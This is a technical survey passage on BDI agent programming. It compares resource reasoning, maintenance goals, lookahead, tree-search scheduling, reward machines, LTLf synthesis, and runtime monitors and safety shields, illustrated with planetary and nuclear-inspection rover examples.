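Thangarajah and Padgham added the resource check to JACK, a commercial BDI platform, and called the result X-JACK. *Reasoning about Goal-Plan Trees in Autonomous Agents* (Shaw, 2010) describes their tests, which compared X-JACK with ordinary JACK on trees of depth two and depth five, varying how many goals ran in parallel and how strongly they competed for resources. X-JACK achieved more goals. The check on conditions and effects also improved results in tests that varied the same factors. Across all the experiments, the reasoning added at most half a second to the running time. When the agent looked for steps to share, it finished slightly sooner than without the reasoning, because it carried out fewer plans.

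Shaw raises two doubts about these results. First, the published tests covered each kind of reasoning separately. When they are combined, one check might count against a plan and another against the only alternative, leaving the agent with no way to decide. Second, the amount of summary information can grow exponentially as trees get deeper. If every goal has two plans and every plan above the lowest level has two subgoals, a tree with two levels of goals contains 10 plans, one with five levels contains 682, and one with eight levels contains 43,690. The half-second time for a tree of depth five is therefore a poor guide to the time a much deeper one would need.

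Shaw and colleagues had already tested the checks in combination in 2008, using Petri nets, which are diagrams of concurrent processes in which tokens move from place to place. They began with resources alone. An agent had 30 goals that drew on five types of consumable resource, in low, medium or high supply, and each action took a simulated 50 milliseconds. They ran each set-up 50 times and compared the agent with one that did not reason about resources.

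The agent without the check started every goal and spread its resources over too many of them, so it finished only a few unless supplies were plentiful. The agent with the check started only the goals it had enough resources to complete, and it finished all of them. With low and medium supplies, it achieved 36% to 96% more goals in about the same time. With high supplies, both agents achieved every goal, and the one with the check was often slightly faster because it preferred plans that needed fewer resources, which tended to have fewer steps.

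They then gave the agents 20 goals whose plans could also interfere with one another or share effects. A medium supply of resources would normally have been too small for all 20, but the reasoning agent saved enough by sharing plans to achieve every goal. With a high supply, the other agent had resources left at the end but still failed at some goals because its plans undid each other's results. The different kinds of reasoning did not produce contradictory recommendations in these tests, which partly answers Shaw's first doubt.

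The size of the improvement depends partly on what the agent is compared with. An agent that starts 30 goals at once with too few resources is easy to improve on. A programmer could avoid much of the waste without summaries by making the agent finish one goal before starting the next. The tests also used simulated plans whose resource needs were known in advance. They show that an agent can use accurate figures with little computation, but a rover on a track with unexpected rocks would not have them.

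### Recharging before the trip

The checks described so far only accept, delay or reject goals, but Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006), in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*, used the check to make an agent act. According to Wu and colleagues, the 2006 method uses summary information to predict whether pursuing the next achievement goal would violate a maintenance condition partway through. If it would, the agent first carries out a preventive plan, such as recharging a rover before a trip. Duff, Thangarajah and Harland returned to the subject in *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents* (2014).

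Suppose the rover has returned from an errand seven cells away and is at the depot with 26 units of charge when an operator asks for a sample from B. The programmer has left the battery test out of the context condition and relies on a maintenance goal instead. A proactive agent finds that the trip needs 30 units, so it recharges before leaving and uses only those 30. A reactive agent with a threshold of 20 sets out at once. After six cells, its charge reaches 20, so it drives back, recharges and starts again. It uses 12 units on the first attempt and 30 on the second, for a total of 42.

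If the summary gives a range, the programmer has to decide which end to use. With 30 units in the battery and a trip to A that needs 24 to 34, an agent that plans for 34 will recharge even if the rover is only going to scoop, while an agent that plans for 24 will set off and may run short if the rover drills. A reactive goal with a safe threshold is a useful backup in the second case, provided the agent tests it often enough.

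Wu and colleagues compared the proactive and reactive versions of Duff's method in the grid simulation described earlier, which re-creates Duff's rover scenario. The rover had between 1 and 15 randomly chosen locations to visit. Wu and colleagues averaged the results over 100 runs. Both versions visited every location, so the comparison was about how much power they used, and the proactive version used less. The authors' explanation is that it could recharge before a trip instead of breaking off halfway. (Their own scheduler, which simulates possible sequences of steps, used less power than either, even with reactive goals.)

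Prediction may not account for the whole saving, because the reactive rover's fixed reserve also sent it home earlier than necessary when it was close to the depot, while the proactive rover's reserve shrank as it approached. Separating the two effects would require a test in which both rovers have the same reserve. Since neither version missed any location, the experiment compares their efficiency, but not how often each would strand a rover that met rocks or had a faulty sensor.

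Wu and colleagues mainly object that the 2006 method assumes the preventive plan does not interact with the agent's other intentions. Suppose the rover has just arrived at A with 28 units of charge when the request for B comes in. Driving to B and then home would take 42 units, so the agent predicts a violation and adopts a plan to recharge. If the plan starts immediately, the rover returns to the depot without the sample from A, even though it had ample charge to collect it first, and the 24 units used on the trip are wasted.

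The agent could avoid this by checking the recharging plan against its other intentions, as it does any new plan. But it then needs a rule for when the recharging plan fails the check. If "at A" is protected and the battery is down to 12 units, the rover must leave at once, with or without the sample, but a filter that treated every protected condition as equally important would keep it there.

### Who writes the labels

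An algorithm can pass labels up the tree, but a programmer must write the ones at the bottom, stating what each plan needs, changes and uses, and revise them whenever the plan changes. Some of this information may already have been written for other purposes. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which uses goal-plan trees to explain an agent's behaviour, attaches a precondition and a postcondition to every action. The programmer would still have to add the resource figures, which are harder to get right because, for example, the power needed to drive somewhere depends on the ground as well as on the program.

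Developers can declare directly which types of goal exclude each other, instead of labelling the effects of each plan in detail. Shaw describes two systems that work this way, by Pokahr and colleagues (2005) and by Tinnemeier and colleagues (2008). Such declarations also leave the agent less to consider when it deliberates. For a cleaning robot, the developer might declare that maintaining the battery inhibits every other type of goal. But the declaration applies whichever plans the agent would have chosen, so a rover with such a rule could not transmit data while charging, even if its transmitter worked at the depot. The developer also has to consider pairs of goal types, and 30 types form 435 pairs.

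Each check covers only the kinds of conflict its designers provided for. Winikoff's *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* criticises earlier mechanisms for lacking a generic, extensible framework that covers a range of interactions. For example, a rover may have to conserve power, meet a deadline and obey an operator's ban on driving after dark. Summaries of battery use will not show that a trip would miss the deadline or break the ban.

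### False alarms and lost alternatives

Suppose the rover is committed to sampling A, by scooping or drilling, when the request for the 10-unit transmission arrives. The total would be 34 units with scooping and 44 with drilling, so a conflict is possible but not certain. A strict agent rejects the transmission. If the rover needs to drill on one trip in ten, nine out of ten of these rejections are unnecessary. In Bratman and colleagues' terms, the filter is clogged. A lenient agent, which rejects a request only when a conflict is certain, has a leaky filter and will be short of power one time in ten.

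A strict check rules out more plans as the agent takes on more goals, since each goal adds possible conflicts with the others. Shaw warns that an agent that tried to avoid every conflict would adopt very few goals or none, because almost any action could interfere with something. Shaw also notes that people and organisations often knowingly take on conflicting goals, and that some of the conflicts resolve themselves.

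The agent can also accept the transmission and rule out drilling. This keeps the total at 34 units and is often the sensible choice, but it removes the rover's alternative to scooping. If the soil at A turns out to be too hard to scoop, a BDI agent would ordinarily try drilling instead. The rover cannot do that without using the charge set aside for the transmission, so it has to give up one of the two goals, even though they passed the compatibility check.

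The highest figure in a summary can also be too low if a plan fails. For a goal, this figure comes from the single plan that uses the most energy, on the assumption that the agent carries out only one. Suppose the rover could scrape the rock for 6 units or drill it for 10. The range for collecting would be 6 to 10, but a rover that scraped without success and then drilled would use 16. The programmer could allow for this by adding the figures for the alternatives together instead of taking the highest. The trip to A would then need between 30 and 40 units, and a strict agent with a 40-unit battery would reject even the smallest additional task, in case the rover had to try both methods.

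## Looking ahead at every step

A check before departure relies on estimates, which may be wrong if the rover meets rocks or finds the soil too hard to scoop. An agent can correct for this with lookahead, which means simulating possible future steps before choosing each action, starting from the charge it has left. It still needs an accurate description of what each action does, but an early mistake no longer commits it to a whole trip.

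### Ruling out actions

*Satisfying Maintenance Goals* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2007) uses lookahead to define how a maintenance goal affects an agent's choices. It does this in GOAL, an agent programming language in which each rule allows an action when the agent's beliefs and goals meet certain conditions. Several rules often apply at once, and the agent may follow any of them.

Their example is a truck that carries two parcels along a road with two stops on the way, so the journey takes three moves. The truck starts with 2 units of fuel and uses 1 per move. The only petrol station is at the first stop, where the truck can fill up to 3 units. It gets there with 1 unit left, and the rules allow it to fill up or drive on. If it drives on, it reaches the second stop with an empty tank and can go no further.

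The programmer now adds a maintenance goal that the fuel must stay above zero. By simulating one action ahead, the agent finds that driving on would violate the goal, so it fills up instead. A reactive goal would need a refuelling plan attached to it, but here ruling out driving on is enough. A condition on the driving rule would have the same effect, but Hindriks and van Riemsdijk argue that a separate goal makes the program clearer and easier to verify.

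With a lookahead of n steps, the agent chooses as follows.

1. It lists the actions that its rules currently allow.
2. For each one, it simulates the action and every possible sequence of actions after it, up to n actions in all.
3. It discards a sequence as soon as a maintenance goal becomes false.
4. It keeps the action if at least one sequence survives, and drops it if none does.
5. It picks any of the actions it has kept. If there are none, it stops or revises its achievement goals.

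(As printed, the pseudocode also drops an action that leaves the agent with nothing further to do, so the truck would never unload its last parcel. An implementation should treat that case as safe.)

Formally, an agent that has passed through k states may take the next step of a run only if the first k + n states of that run all satisfy the maintenance goals. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk prove four things about this rule:

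- With infinite lookahead, the agent follows exactly those runs of the original program that never violate a maintenance goal.
- With finite lookahead, it may also enter a dead end, where every further action would lead to a violation within n steps. It then stops.
- A longer lookahead is at least as restrictive as a shorter one.
- If the agent can undo any action, and has at least one safe action at the start, a lookahead of one step allows the same runs as an infinite lookahead.

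Even an agent that looks only one step ahead therefore never violates a maintenance goal, as far as it believes, because it stops before taking a step that would violate one. This assumes that the world stays the same when the agent does nothing, so it would not work for an aircraft, or for a rover whose heater drains the battery while it is parked.

The theorem about undoing actions does not help the rover either, because driving back one cell restores its position but not its charge. Even when an agent can undo every action, the theorem guarantees only that it can keep acting, and it might do so by taking a step and reversing it forever.

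### How far ahead to look

The rover's run from A to B shows what a short lookahead can miss. The rover leaves A with 28 units and passes the depot without recharging. This time each one-cell move is a separate action. The rover can turn back at any point, but it keeps heading for B unless lookahead rules that out.

| Steps of lookahead | Where the rover stops or turns | Charge at that point | Result |
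|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Site B, 15 cells past the depot | 1 | Stops and cannot get home |
| 4 | 12 cells past the depot | 4 | Stops and cannot get home |
| 7 | 9 cells past the depot | 7 | Stops and cannot get home |
| 8 or more | 8 cells past the depot | 8 | Turns back and reaches the depot |

The maintenance goal "the battery is not empty, or the rover is at the depot" stays true in every row. With too short a lookahead, the agent discovers the problem too late to turn back. Eight steps are enough here, but a rover that drives straight out from the depot on a full battery must turn back at 20 cells, and it needs a lookahead of 20 steps to detect this. Any fixed number is therefore arbitrary unless the programmer knows how long a mistake can take to show. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk accept this and leave the programmer to choose the number from knowledge of the domain.

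Looking a very large number of steps ahead is safer but takes much more computation. With two possible actions at each step, a lookahead of 8 steps covers 256 sequences and one of 20 steps covers over a million. On a grid with four directions, 20 steps give about 1.1 trillion. The agent can avoid much of this work by recognising states it has already examined, though this helps less when it has many goals and plans to keep track of.

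A longer lookahead can also make the agent miss an achievement goal. The rover that looks one step ahead reaches B and can still collect a sample there, whereas the one that looks eight steps ahead turns back without it. The second rover does better only if getting home matters more than the sample.

Hindriks, van der Hoek and van Riemsdijk proposed a remedy in *Agent Programming with Temporally Extended Goals* (2009). The programmer writes the end point into the goal, as in "fuel until at the gas station", and the agent looks ahead as far as that point. For the rover, the goal would be "some charge until at the depot". A simulated run succeeds if the rover has charge all the way to the depot, and fails if the battery runs out first. The agent looks ahead 8 steps if the depot is 8 cells away, or 20 if it is 20 cells away. Because "until" requires the rover to reach the depot, the agent also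 rejects the plan of parking at B.

The search ends on its own here because the rover can make at most 40 moves on one charge. Other goals have no such limit. An agent that must keep a gate shut until a visitor arrives could simulate waiting forever, so it would need a cap on the number of steps.

### Sampling possible futures

An agent with several intentions usually has too many possible orders of steps to simulate them all. Monte Carlo tree search simulates a sample of them, spending more effort on the choices that have turned out well so far. *Action-level intention selection for BDI agents* (Yao and Logan, 2016) uses it in a scheduler called SA, which decides at every step which intention to advance. In their tests, SA achieved more goals than existing methods and varied less in how long it took.

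Wu and colleagues extended SA to maintenance goals and called the result SA_M. Each maintenance goal has a condition, a set of recovery plans that can restore the condition, and a time after which the agent drops the goal. The root of the search tree represents the current state of the environment, the agent's goal-plan trees and a pointer to the current step in each. Each branch represents a choice of next action. The scheduler builds the tree by repeating four phases.

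1. **Selection.** It starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing the most promising branch each time, until it reaches a node with no children.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a child for each step the agent could take next, including steps from recovery plans. A reactive goal's recovery plans are available only in states where its condition is false. A proactive goal's recovery plans are always available.
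3. **Simulation.** From one of the new nodes, it makes random choices until the simulated run ends. A run ends when the agent has achieved all its achievement goals and every maintenance condition holds, when it can no longer achieve any of the remaining goals, or when it cannot restore a condition that has failed.
4. **Back-propagation.** It passes the result up to every node between the new one and the root, which changes the branches it will favour in the next round.

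When the scheduler has used up its computing budget, the agent carries out the best first action. It then searches again from the state it has reached.

"Most promising" has a precise meaning in the selection phase. The single-player version of the search, by Schadd and colleagues, gives each child node the value

```
m + C * sqrt(ln(N) / n) + sqrt((Q - n * m^2 + D) / n)
```

where m is the child's average score, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to its parent, Q the sum of its squared scores, and C and D constants. The first term favours children that have scored well and the second favours those with few visits. The third favours children with widely varying scores, because a branch with a poor average may still contain one excellent run, and the agent needs only one.

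In the example, the rover is at A with 28 units of charge, has not yet collected the sample and has already adopted the trip to B. Its possible next steps include collecting the sample and driving straight to B. Every simulated run that starts with the drive to B leaves the rover there with 1 unit and no way to recharge. In some of the runs that start with collecting the sample, the rover then recharges at the depot and visits B, achieving both goals. The scheduler would return to that branch more and more often, and the agent would collect the sample. Because recovery plans are part of the same search, the agent can also finish collecting before it goes to recharge, which was not possible with the method of Duff and colleagues.

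SA_M is less strict than the lookahead rule in GOAL. When a reactive condition fails, the agent may continue with its other goals and restore the condition later. This delay is reasonable if the condition includes a safety margin, such as a 20% minimum charge, but not if the condition is the actual limit that the agent must stay within.

The search can also miss the only safe order. For example, the rover may have to complete four trips of four actions each, one trip at a time. A simulation that picks at random among the unfinished trips at every step has a 1 in 13,824 chance of finding a safe order, so a thousand such simulations would have about a 7% chance of finding one. The actual search does better because it learns which early choices to favour, but it is not guaranteed to find a safe order.

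Wu and colleagues tested SA_M in the same grid simulation as the two versions of Duff's method. Before each decision, the scheduler ran 100 rounds of 10 simulations each. The table ranks all four agents by the average battery power they used.

| Method | Type of maintenance goal | Battery power used |
|---|---|---|
| SA_M | Proactive | Least |
| SA_M | Reactive | Second least |
| Duff and colleagues | Proactive | Second most |
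| Duff and colleagues | Reactive | Most |

SA_M also achieved every goal, so its results, like those of the older methods, concern efficiency rather than violations. Much of its advantage may also have little to do with maintenance. Its lead over the proactive version of the older method grew with the number of locations, and Wu and colleagues attribute the lead partly to merging actions that several goals share. A rover that visits three neighbouring sites in one trip saves power whatever kind of battery goal it has.

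These simulations assume that the agent knows the state of the world. *Intention Progression Under Uncertainty* (2020) introduced a related scheduler, SAU, for agents that have uncertain beliefs and so may not know whether a plan is applicable or an action is possible. SAU could help a rover that is uncertain of its battery level, but not one that treats a faulty sensor's readings as certain.

### Tracking goals with reward machines

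Some constraints apply only to a particular task, such as reaching A without falling into a hole. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (Yao, Alechina and Logan, 2024) extended the tree search to such goals, which combine a state to reach with a condition to keep on the way. Programmers could already state both kinds of requirement in PRS, but they had to write special plans to make the agent keep the condition. The 2009 work on GOAL had only sketched how an agent would choose its actions.

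Goal-plan trees are poorly suited to these goals. If an agent has to achieve p and q in either order, the tree must include both orders, and it can grow exponentially with the number of goals. The tree also cannot represent a condition that must hold throughout a plan. Yao and colleagues therefore replace the trees with reward machines, which came from reinforcement learning. Dann, Yao and colleagues had earlier used reward machines in scheduling to represent other agents' goals, in *Multi-Agent Intention Progression with Reward Machines*.

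A reward machine is a small state machine that records how far a task has progressed. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a finite set of events. For each state and event, a transition function gives the next state and a reward function gives a number or minus infinity. The goal "no hole until at A" becomes this machine:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
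|---|---|---|---|
| Under way | Neither at A nor in a hole | Under way | 0 |
| Under way | At A | Finished | 1 |
| Under way | In a hole | Failed | Minus infinity |

The machine for "never an empty battery" stays in its initial state, with a reward of 0, until the battery is empty, and then moves to a failed state with a reward of minus infinity. A third machine, for the goal of carrying out an experiment and then returning to base, moves to an intermediate state after the experiment and gives its reward only when the agent returns.

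The agent updates all its machines after every observation, including those for suspended intentions. One visit to the base can therefore advance several goals. When a machine reaches a finished or failed state, the agent drops the corresponding goal and any plans for achieving it.

To choose the next step, the agent uses a tree search like the one in SA_M. It also searches over which event to aim for next, and scores each simulated run by adding up the rewards for the goals achieved. Any run that enters a hole or empties the battery scores minus infinity, so the agent avoids it if the search has found something better. The reward machine registers a failure, such as the rover driving into a hole, only after it has happened, and does not block any actions.

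This arrangement lets a programmer reuse an ordinary driving plan on ground with holes instead of writing a new one that avoids the holes. Some plans can be policies learned through reinforcement learning, because the scheduler only needs each plan to supply its next step.

The scheduler runs several simulations from each new node and keeps the highest score. If nine runs end in a hole and one gets through, the node receives the successful run's score. This makes sense when actions always have their expected effects, as Yao and colleagues assume, because the agent can repeat the successful run exactly. But if the rover sometimes slips, the same rule would make a dangerous route look safe.

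Yao and colleagues tested the method on a 21 by 21 grid with 10 randomly placed holes and a base in the centre. The rover had a battery of 50 units and used one for every move and every experiment. It had to carry out between 8 and 15 experiments and return to base, and it could recharge only once. Its score was the number of experiments completed, or minus infinity if it entered a hole or ran out of power. These are the averages over 50 runs for each number of experiments:

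| Experiments requested | Average score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 |
| 12 | 11.9 |
| 13 | 12.75 |
| 14 | 13.6 |
| 15 | 14.5 |

Even with 15 experiments to do, the agent completed more than 96% of them. Some of the shortfall was probably unavoidable, since two batteries' worth of charge may not have been enough for every random layout. The driving plans took the shortest route and ignored the holes, and the scheduler chose between whole plans instead of single moves. The rover could therefore avoid the holes only by choosing suitable plans and ordering its journeys. The prototype took about 50 milliseconds to choose a plan when the agent had 15 intentions.

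This test is more informative about standing goals than Wu and colleagues' test, because a single violation would have made the average minus infinity. If the averages include every run, the rover never entered a hole or emptied its battery in 400 runs. But Yao and colleagues did not compare their scheduler with another method, and the rover's actions always had the effects that the scheduler predicted.

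The rover also needed a separate goal to recharge, because "never an empty battery" has no plan attached. It can influence when the rover recharges but cannot cause it to adopt a recharging plan. One recharge was enough for this test. For a longer mission, a programmer would have to know how many recharges to request, or use a maintenance goal with recovery plans, as in SA_M.

### Computing the safe steps in advance

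No agent can simulate infinitely many steps, but if its model of the world has a finite number of states, it can get a similar result by working backwards. For example, if the rover must always be able to return to the depot, the agent starts with the set of states in which the rover is already there. It then adds every state in which some action is certain to lead into the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The first round adds positions one cell away with at least 1 unit of charge, the second adds positions two cells away with at least 2 units, and so on. The final set contains every state in which the charge is at least the distance to the depot. During the trip, the agent can check a step by looking up whether it leads to a state in the set.

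De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to a BDI agent's intentions in *Managing an Agent’s Changing Intentions Using LTLf Synthesis*. LTLf is linear temporal logic on finite traces, and synthesis means computing a strategy that satisfies a formula no matter how the environment behaves. They object that schedulers that interleave ready-made plans are incomplete, meaning they may fail to achieve a set of goals even when some course of action would achieve them all. In their system, the programmer describes the possible actions and the goals, and the agent works out what to do without a plan library.

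The system turns each goal into an automaton that tracks progress much as a reward machine does. It combines these automata with one for the environment and works backwards from the states in which the agent has achieved all its goals. The resulting strategy gives the agent every action after which it can still be sure of success, so the agent can choose among them on other grounds, such as saving time.

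When a second goal arrives halfway through a trip, the agent needs a new strategy. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, show how to compute one without losing the progress already made. If the rover's first goal was to sample A and then return, and it has already taken the sample, the automaton for that goal is in a state where only the return remains. The agent combines the automaton, starting from that state, with a new one for the second goal and searches for a strategy that guarantees both goals. If none exists, the agent learns this before it accepts the second goal.

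In *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues add priorities. The agent accepts a new goal only if it can guarantee that goal together with all those of higher priority. A programmer can therefore protect a standing goal by giving it the highest priority.

These guarantees can take a great deal of computation. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment and doubly exponentially (the exponent itself grows exponentially) with the size of the goals. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* notes that automata of the worst-case size are rare in practice. In the 2025 experiments, a system that stored its automata and reused its strategies for individual goals often took about a tenth as long to add a new lowest-priority goal as one that computed a strategy for all the goals together.

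Because the traces are finite, a standing goal "always p" applies only until the agent has completed its task. A rover with the goals "always some charge" and "eventually a sample from B" could satisfy both by taking the sample and finishing at B with 1 unit of charge left. The programmer therefore has to include the return journey in the task, as Yao and colleagues did for their experiments.

Synthesis can also produce very cautious strategies, because it requires the agent to succeed whatever the environment does. The lookahead rule in GOAL, by contrast, keeps an action if at least one continuation is safe, because it assumes the agent controls which continuation happens. Suppose the round trip to A uses 24 units of battery when the track is clear, but rocks could double the energy needed to cross any cell. The trip might then use 48 units, which is more than the battery holds, so under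 synthesis the agent would refuse to sample A at all.

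## Monitoring execution and blocking a violating step

A rover can also set out for A without a guarantee of getting back, as long as something checks each step and stops the rover in time. The checker is a monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports any violation of a given property. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, points out that monitoring works even without a model of the system. A monitor can therefore be useful on a track where the rocks are unknown.

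### Reporting, correcting and preventing

In *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, Cassar (2018) distinguishes three uses of a monitor. In runtime verification, it only reports. In runtime adaptation, it responds to a violation with a remedy, which need not undo the damage. In runtime enforcement, it acts before the violation happens, by blocking an event or inserting one of its own.

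*Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents* (Farrell, Ferrando and Xu, 2025) describes a monitor that is an example of verification. Before deployment, an analyst models the agent as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. While the agent runs, the monitor updates the chain with the events it observes. It can then report, for instance, the probability that the agent will complete its task given the plan it has selected. The monitor does not act on that probability itself, though people may. *RV4JaCa* (2022) verifies conversations by checking the messages that agents exchange.

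In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) proposes a form of adaptation in which a programmer specifies a pattern of past events, a property that should hold once the pattern has occurred, and optional countermeasures in case it does not. A countermeasure may even replace one of the agent's software components. The agent suspends its current activities while it carries out the check.

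A reactive maintenance goal resembles adaptation because the agent acts after the condition has failed. If the condition must never fail, as with a rover that cannot recharge once its battery is empty, the agent needs enforcement.

### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor has to judge a trace that isn't finished. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) therefore uses three verdicts: "violated" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The paper also describes how to turn a formula into a monitor.

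1. Build one automaton that accepts the infinite traces satisfying the formula, and another that accepts those violating it.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept some infinite trace.
3. Use the marked states to read finite traces. The first automaton now shows whether the formula can still come out true, and the second whether it can still come out false.
4. Make both automata deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state. Then combine them into a single machine and merge any states that behave alike.

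The example comes from C++ programming, where a program can run into trouble if it starts a thread (a strand of work that runs alongside the rest) before it has finished initialising. The formula is "no thread starts until initialisation is finished", and the resulting machine has three states, one for each verdict.

| Current verdict | Event | Next verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | Neither a thread start nor the end of initialisation | Inconclusive |
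| Inconclusive | Initialisation finishes | Satisfied |
| Inconclusive | A thread starts before initialisation finishes | Violated |

The reward machine for "no hole until at A" had the same structure, with rewards in place of verdicts. Bollig proves that a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is permanent, so the monitor can then stop reading. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) discusses another technique, formula progression, which evaluates the formula one state at a time.

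In the worst case, the number of states in the machine grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but in practice the machine is usually small. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a widely used collection of specification patterns, and almost all of them had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. The program builds the machine once and then makes only one transition per event.

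For a standing goal such as "always some charge", the machine has only two states, because no finite trace can show that the battery will never be empty. The monitor reports "inconclusive" until the battery runs out, and "violated" from then on.

These verdicts come as early as the formula allows, but that may be too late for the rover. Suppose its goal is "some charge until at the depot", and it is nine cells past the depot with 7 units left, so it can no longer get back. The monitor still reports "inconclusive", because the formula allows the next event to be the rover's arrival at the depot. It reports a violation seven moves later, when the battery is empty. Bollig explains that classical monitoring treats the system as a black box that could produce any sequence of events. Bollig also defines a monitor that uses a model of the system and gives a verdict once every execution the model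 allows, given the observations so far, would have the same result. If the model included the cost of driving and the position of the only charger, this monitor would report the violation at the ninth cell.

### Attaching a shield to a plan

Ferrando and Cardoso combined monitors of this kind with enforcement in *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents* (2022). A safety shield is a monitor attached to a BDI plan, and it stops any step that would violate a stated property. They gave a fuller account in 2023.

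Their main example is a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. It starts at waypoint 1 and has to inspect the barrels there and at waypoint 3. The agent has two plans for this goal. The fast one goes through waypoint 2 and the slower one through waypoint 4. The programmer shields the fast plan by writing an annotation above it:

```
@shield1["always not +rad(high)"]
+!inspect_plant : fast
    <- ...
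```

Here `+rad(high)` is the event of adding the belief that radiation is high. (The formula in the 2023 paper is "always `+rad(low)`". Taken literally, that requires every event to be a low reading, so the first inspection would violate it. The version above expresses what they intend.)

Formally, a shield is a tuple ⟨σ, φ, i, ids⟩, where σ records the events in the plan so far, φ is the formula, i is the stack of plans that was waiting when the shielded plan began, and ids lists the plans that the agent has already tried. The agent needs ids only for recovery. The interpreter handles a shield in four stages.

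1. **Adoption.** When the agent adopts an annotated plan, the interpreter attaches a shield with an empty record to the intention. If the intention already has shields, the new one joins them.
2. **Subgoals and beliefs.** When the intention produces an event e, such as a new subgoal, the interpreter tests whether σ · e ⊨ φ for every attached shield, where σ · e is the record with e added at the end. If every test succeeds and the agent has an applicable plan, the interpreter adds e to the records. If any test fails, the interpreter returns no relevant plans for the event, so a subgoal fails as it would if the plan library had nothing to offer.
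3. **Actions.** Before running an action a, the interpreter tests σ · a in the same way. If a test fails, it discards the action and posts a failure event for the goal that the plan was serving.
4. **Completion.** When the plan finishes, the stack is the same as the one stored in i, and the interpreter removes the shield.

A monitor for an "always" formula never returns "satisfied", so ⊨ in these tests must mean that the record has not violated the formula so far.

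The second stage treats beliefs less strictly than subgoals. Under the published rule, a subgoal that fails the test leads to a failure event, but a belief event only goes back into the queue. The prototype closes this gap by testing each belief update before the agent makes it.

Shields accumulate when plans are nested. The nuclear rover's main plan posts a subgoal for each inspection, and in a second version of the example the inspection plan has its own shield, which compares the radiation reading with what the rover finds at the barrel. During an inspection, every step must pass both shields. The inner shield's record starts at the beginning of the inspection, and the outer shield's record starts at the beginning of the mission. When the inspection ends, the interpreter removes the inner shield and keeps the outer one.

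### How a shield differs from a context condition

A shield and a context condition can express similar requirements, and both belong to a plan.

| | Context condition | Safety shield | Maintenance goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent tests it | Once, before the plan starts | Before each step of the plan and its subplans | During every plan |
| What it can refer to | Current beliefs | Actions and changes of belief, with temporal operators | Current beliefs, and predictions if it is proactive |
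| What happens if the test fails | The agent chooses another plan | The agent stops the step and the plan fails | The agent adopts a plan to restore or protect the condition |

Rocks lengthened the trip to B. A shield could have stopped the outward drive after 20 moves, with 20 units left for the return trip, if the plan had driven one cell at a time and recorded when its reserve reached the minimum.

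Ferrando and Cardoso compare shields with proactive maintenance goals, which also act before a violation. A shield only rules out options, much as a maintenance goal does in GOAL. They note that it adds no knowledge of what to do instead, so the rover would still need a plan for getting home from its twentieth move.

### The instrumented plan

Building shields into Jason itself would mean changing the source code of its interpreter. The prototype avoids this by rewriting the annotated plans before the agent runs. It works in JaCaMo, a framework that combines Jason with a programmable environment. One component of that environment stores all of an agent's shields, and a Java library called LamaConv supplies the monitors. After rewriting, a simplified version of the fast plan looks like this:

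```
+!inspect_plant : fast <-
    add_shield("always not +rad(high)");
    update_shields(inspect(wp1));  !inspect(wp1);
    update_shields(move_to(wp2));  move_to(wp2, R2);
    update_shields(+rad(R2));      +rad(R2);
    update_shields(move_to(wp3));  move_to(wp3, R3);
    update_shields(+rad(R3));      +rad(R3);
    update_shields(inspect(wp3));  !inspect(wp3);
    remove_shield("always not +rad(high)").
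```

The rewritten plan contains a test before each command. If the command would violate any active shield, `update_shields` fails, which makes the plan fail before the command runs. When the requirement changes, the programmer only has to change the shield's formula. A programmer who wrote the tests by hand would have to add them to every plan and revise them whenever the requirement changed.

Ferrando and Cardoso timed the prototype using dummy actions and subplans. Rewriting about 1,000 plans took less than half a second. At runtime, they compared a plan without a shield to the same plan with a shield checking half or all of its commands. The extra time was noticeable, but it grew in proportion to the number of commands, because a monitor takes constant time per command. The pattern was similar when they ran several shielded plans of 50 commands each in parallel.

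Nested plans were the slowest, since each level adds a shield that the agent has to update. Suppose ten plans each have a shield and five commands. If the plans run in parallel, the agent makes 50 tests. If each plan calls the next, a command in the tenth plan has to pass ten shields, and the total rises to 275. Ferrando and Cardoso consider such deep nesting unlikely in practice, and suggest that storing each shield in a separate component might speed up nested plans.

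These tests measure the overhead of shields. The evidence that shields keep an agent safe is a worked example, the nuclear rover, with no count of violations avoided.

### What the shield stops in the nuclear plant

The rover's radiation sensor takes a reading when the rover arrives at a waypoint, and the action `move_to` returns that reading. Suppose radiation is high at waypoint 2.

| Command | Result of the test | What happens |
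|---|---|---|
| `move_to(wp2, R2)` | Passes, because the record contains no high reading | The rover drives to waypoint 2 and measures high radiation |
| `+rad(high)` | Fails | The plan fails before the agent adds the belief |
| `move_to(wp3, R3)` | The plan never gets this far | The rover does not go on to waypoint 3 by this route |

The shield responds only after the rover has entered the radiation. Ferrando and Cardoso describe the property to match: the rover should not keep moving to the next waypoint once it perceives a high level. The shield enforces that rule, but most people would want the rover to stay out of high radiation altogether. The shield provides only adaptation for that stricter rule, since the agent backs out and tries the route through waypoint 4 after the exposure has begun.

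The shield also blocks an odd command, the belief update. In the rewritten plan, the test fails on this update, so the agent never adds the belief that radiation is high, even though it still is. Unless the programmer stores the reading somewhere else, a later plan could send the rover back to waypoint 2.

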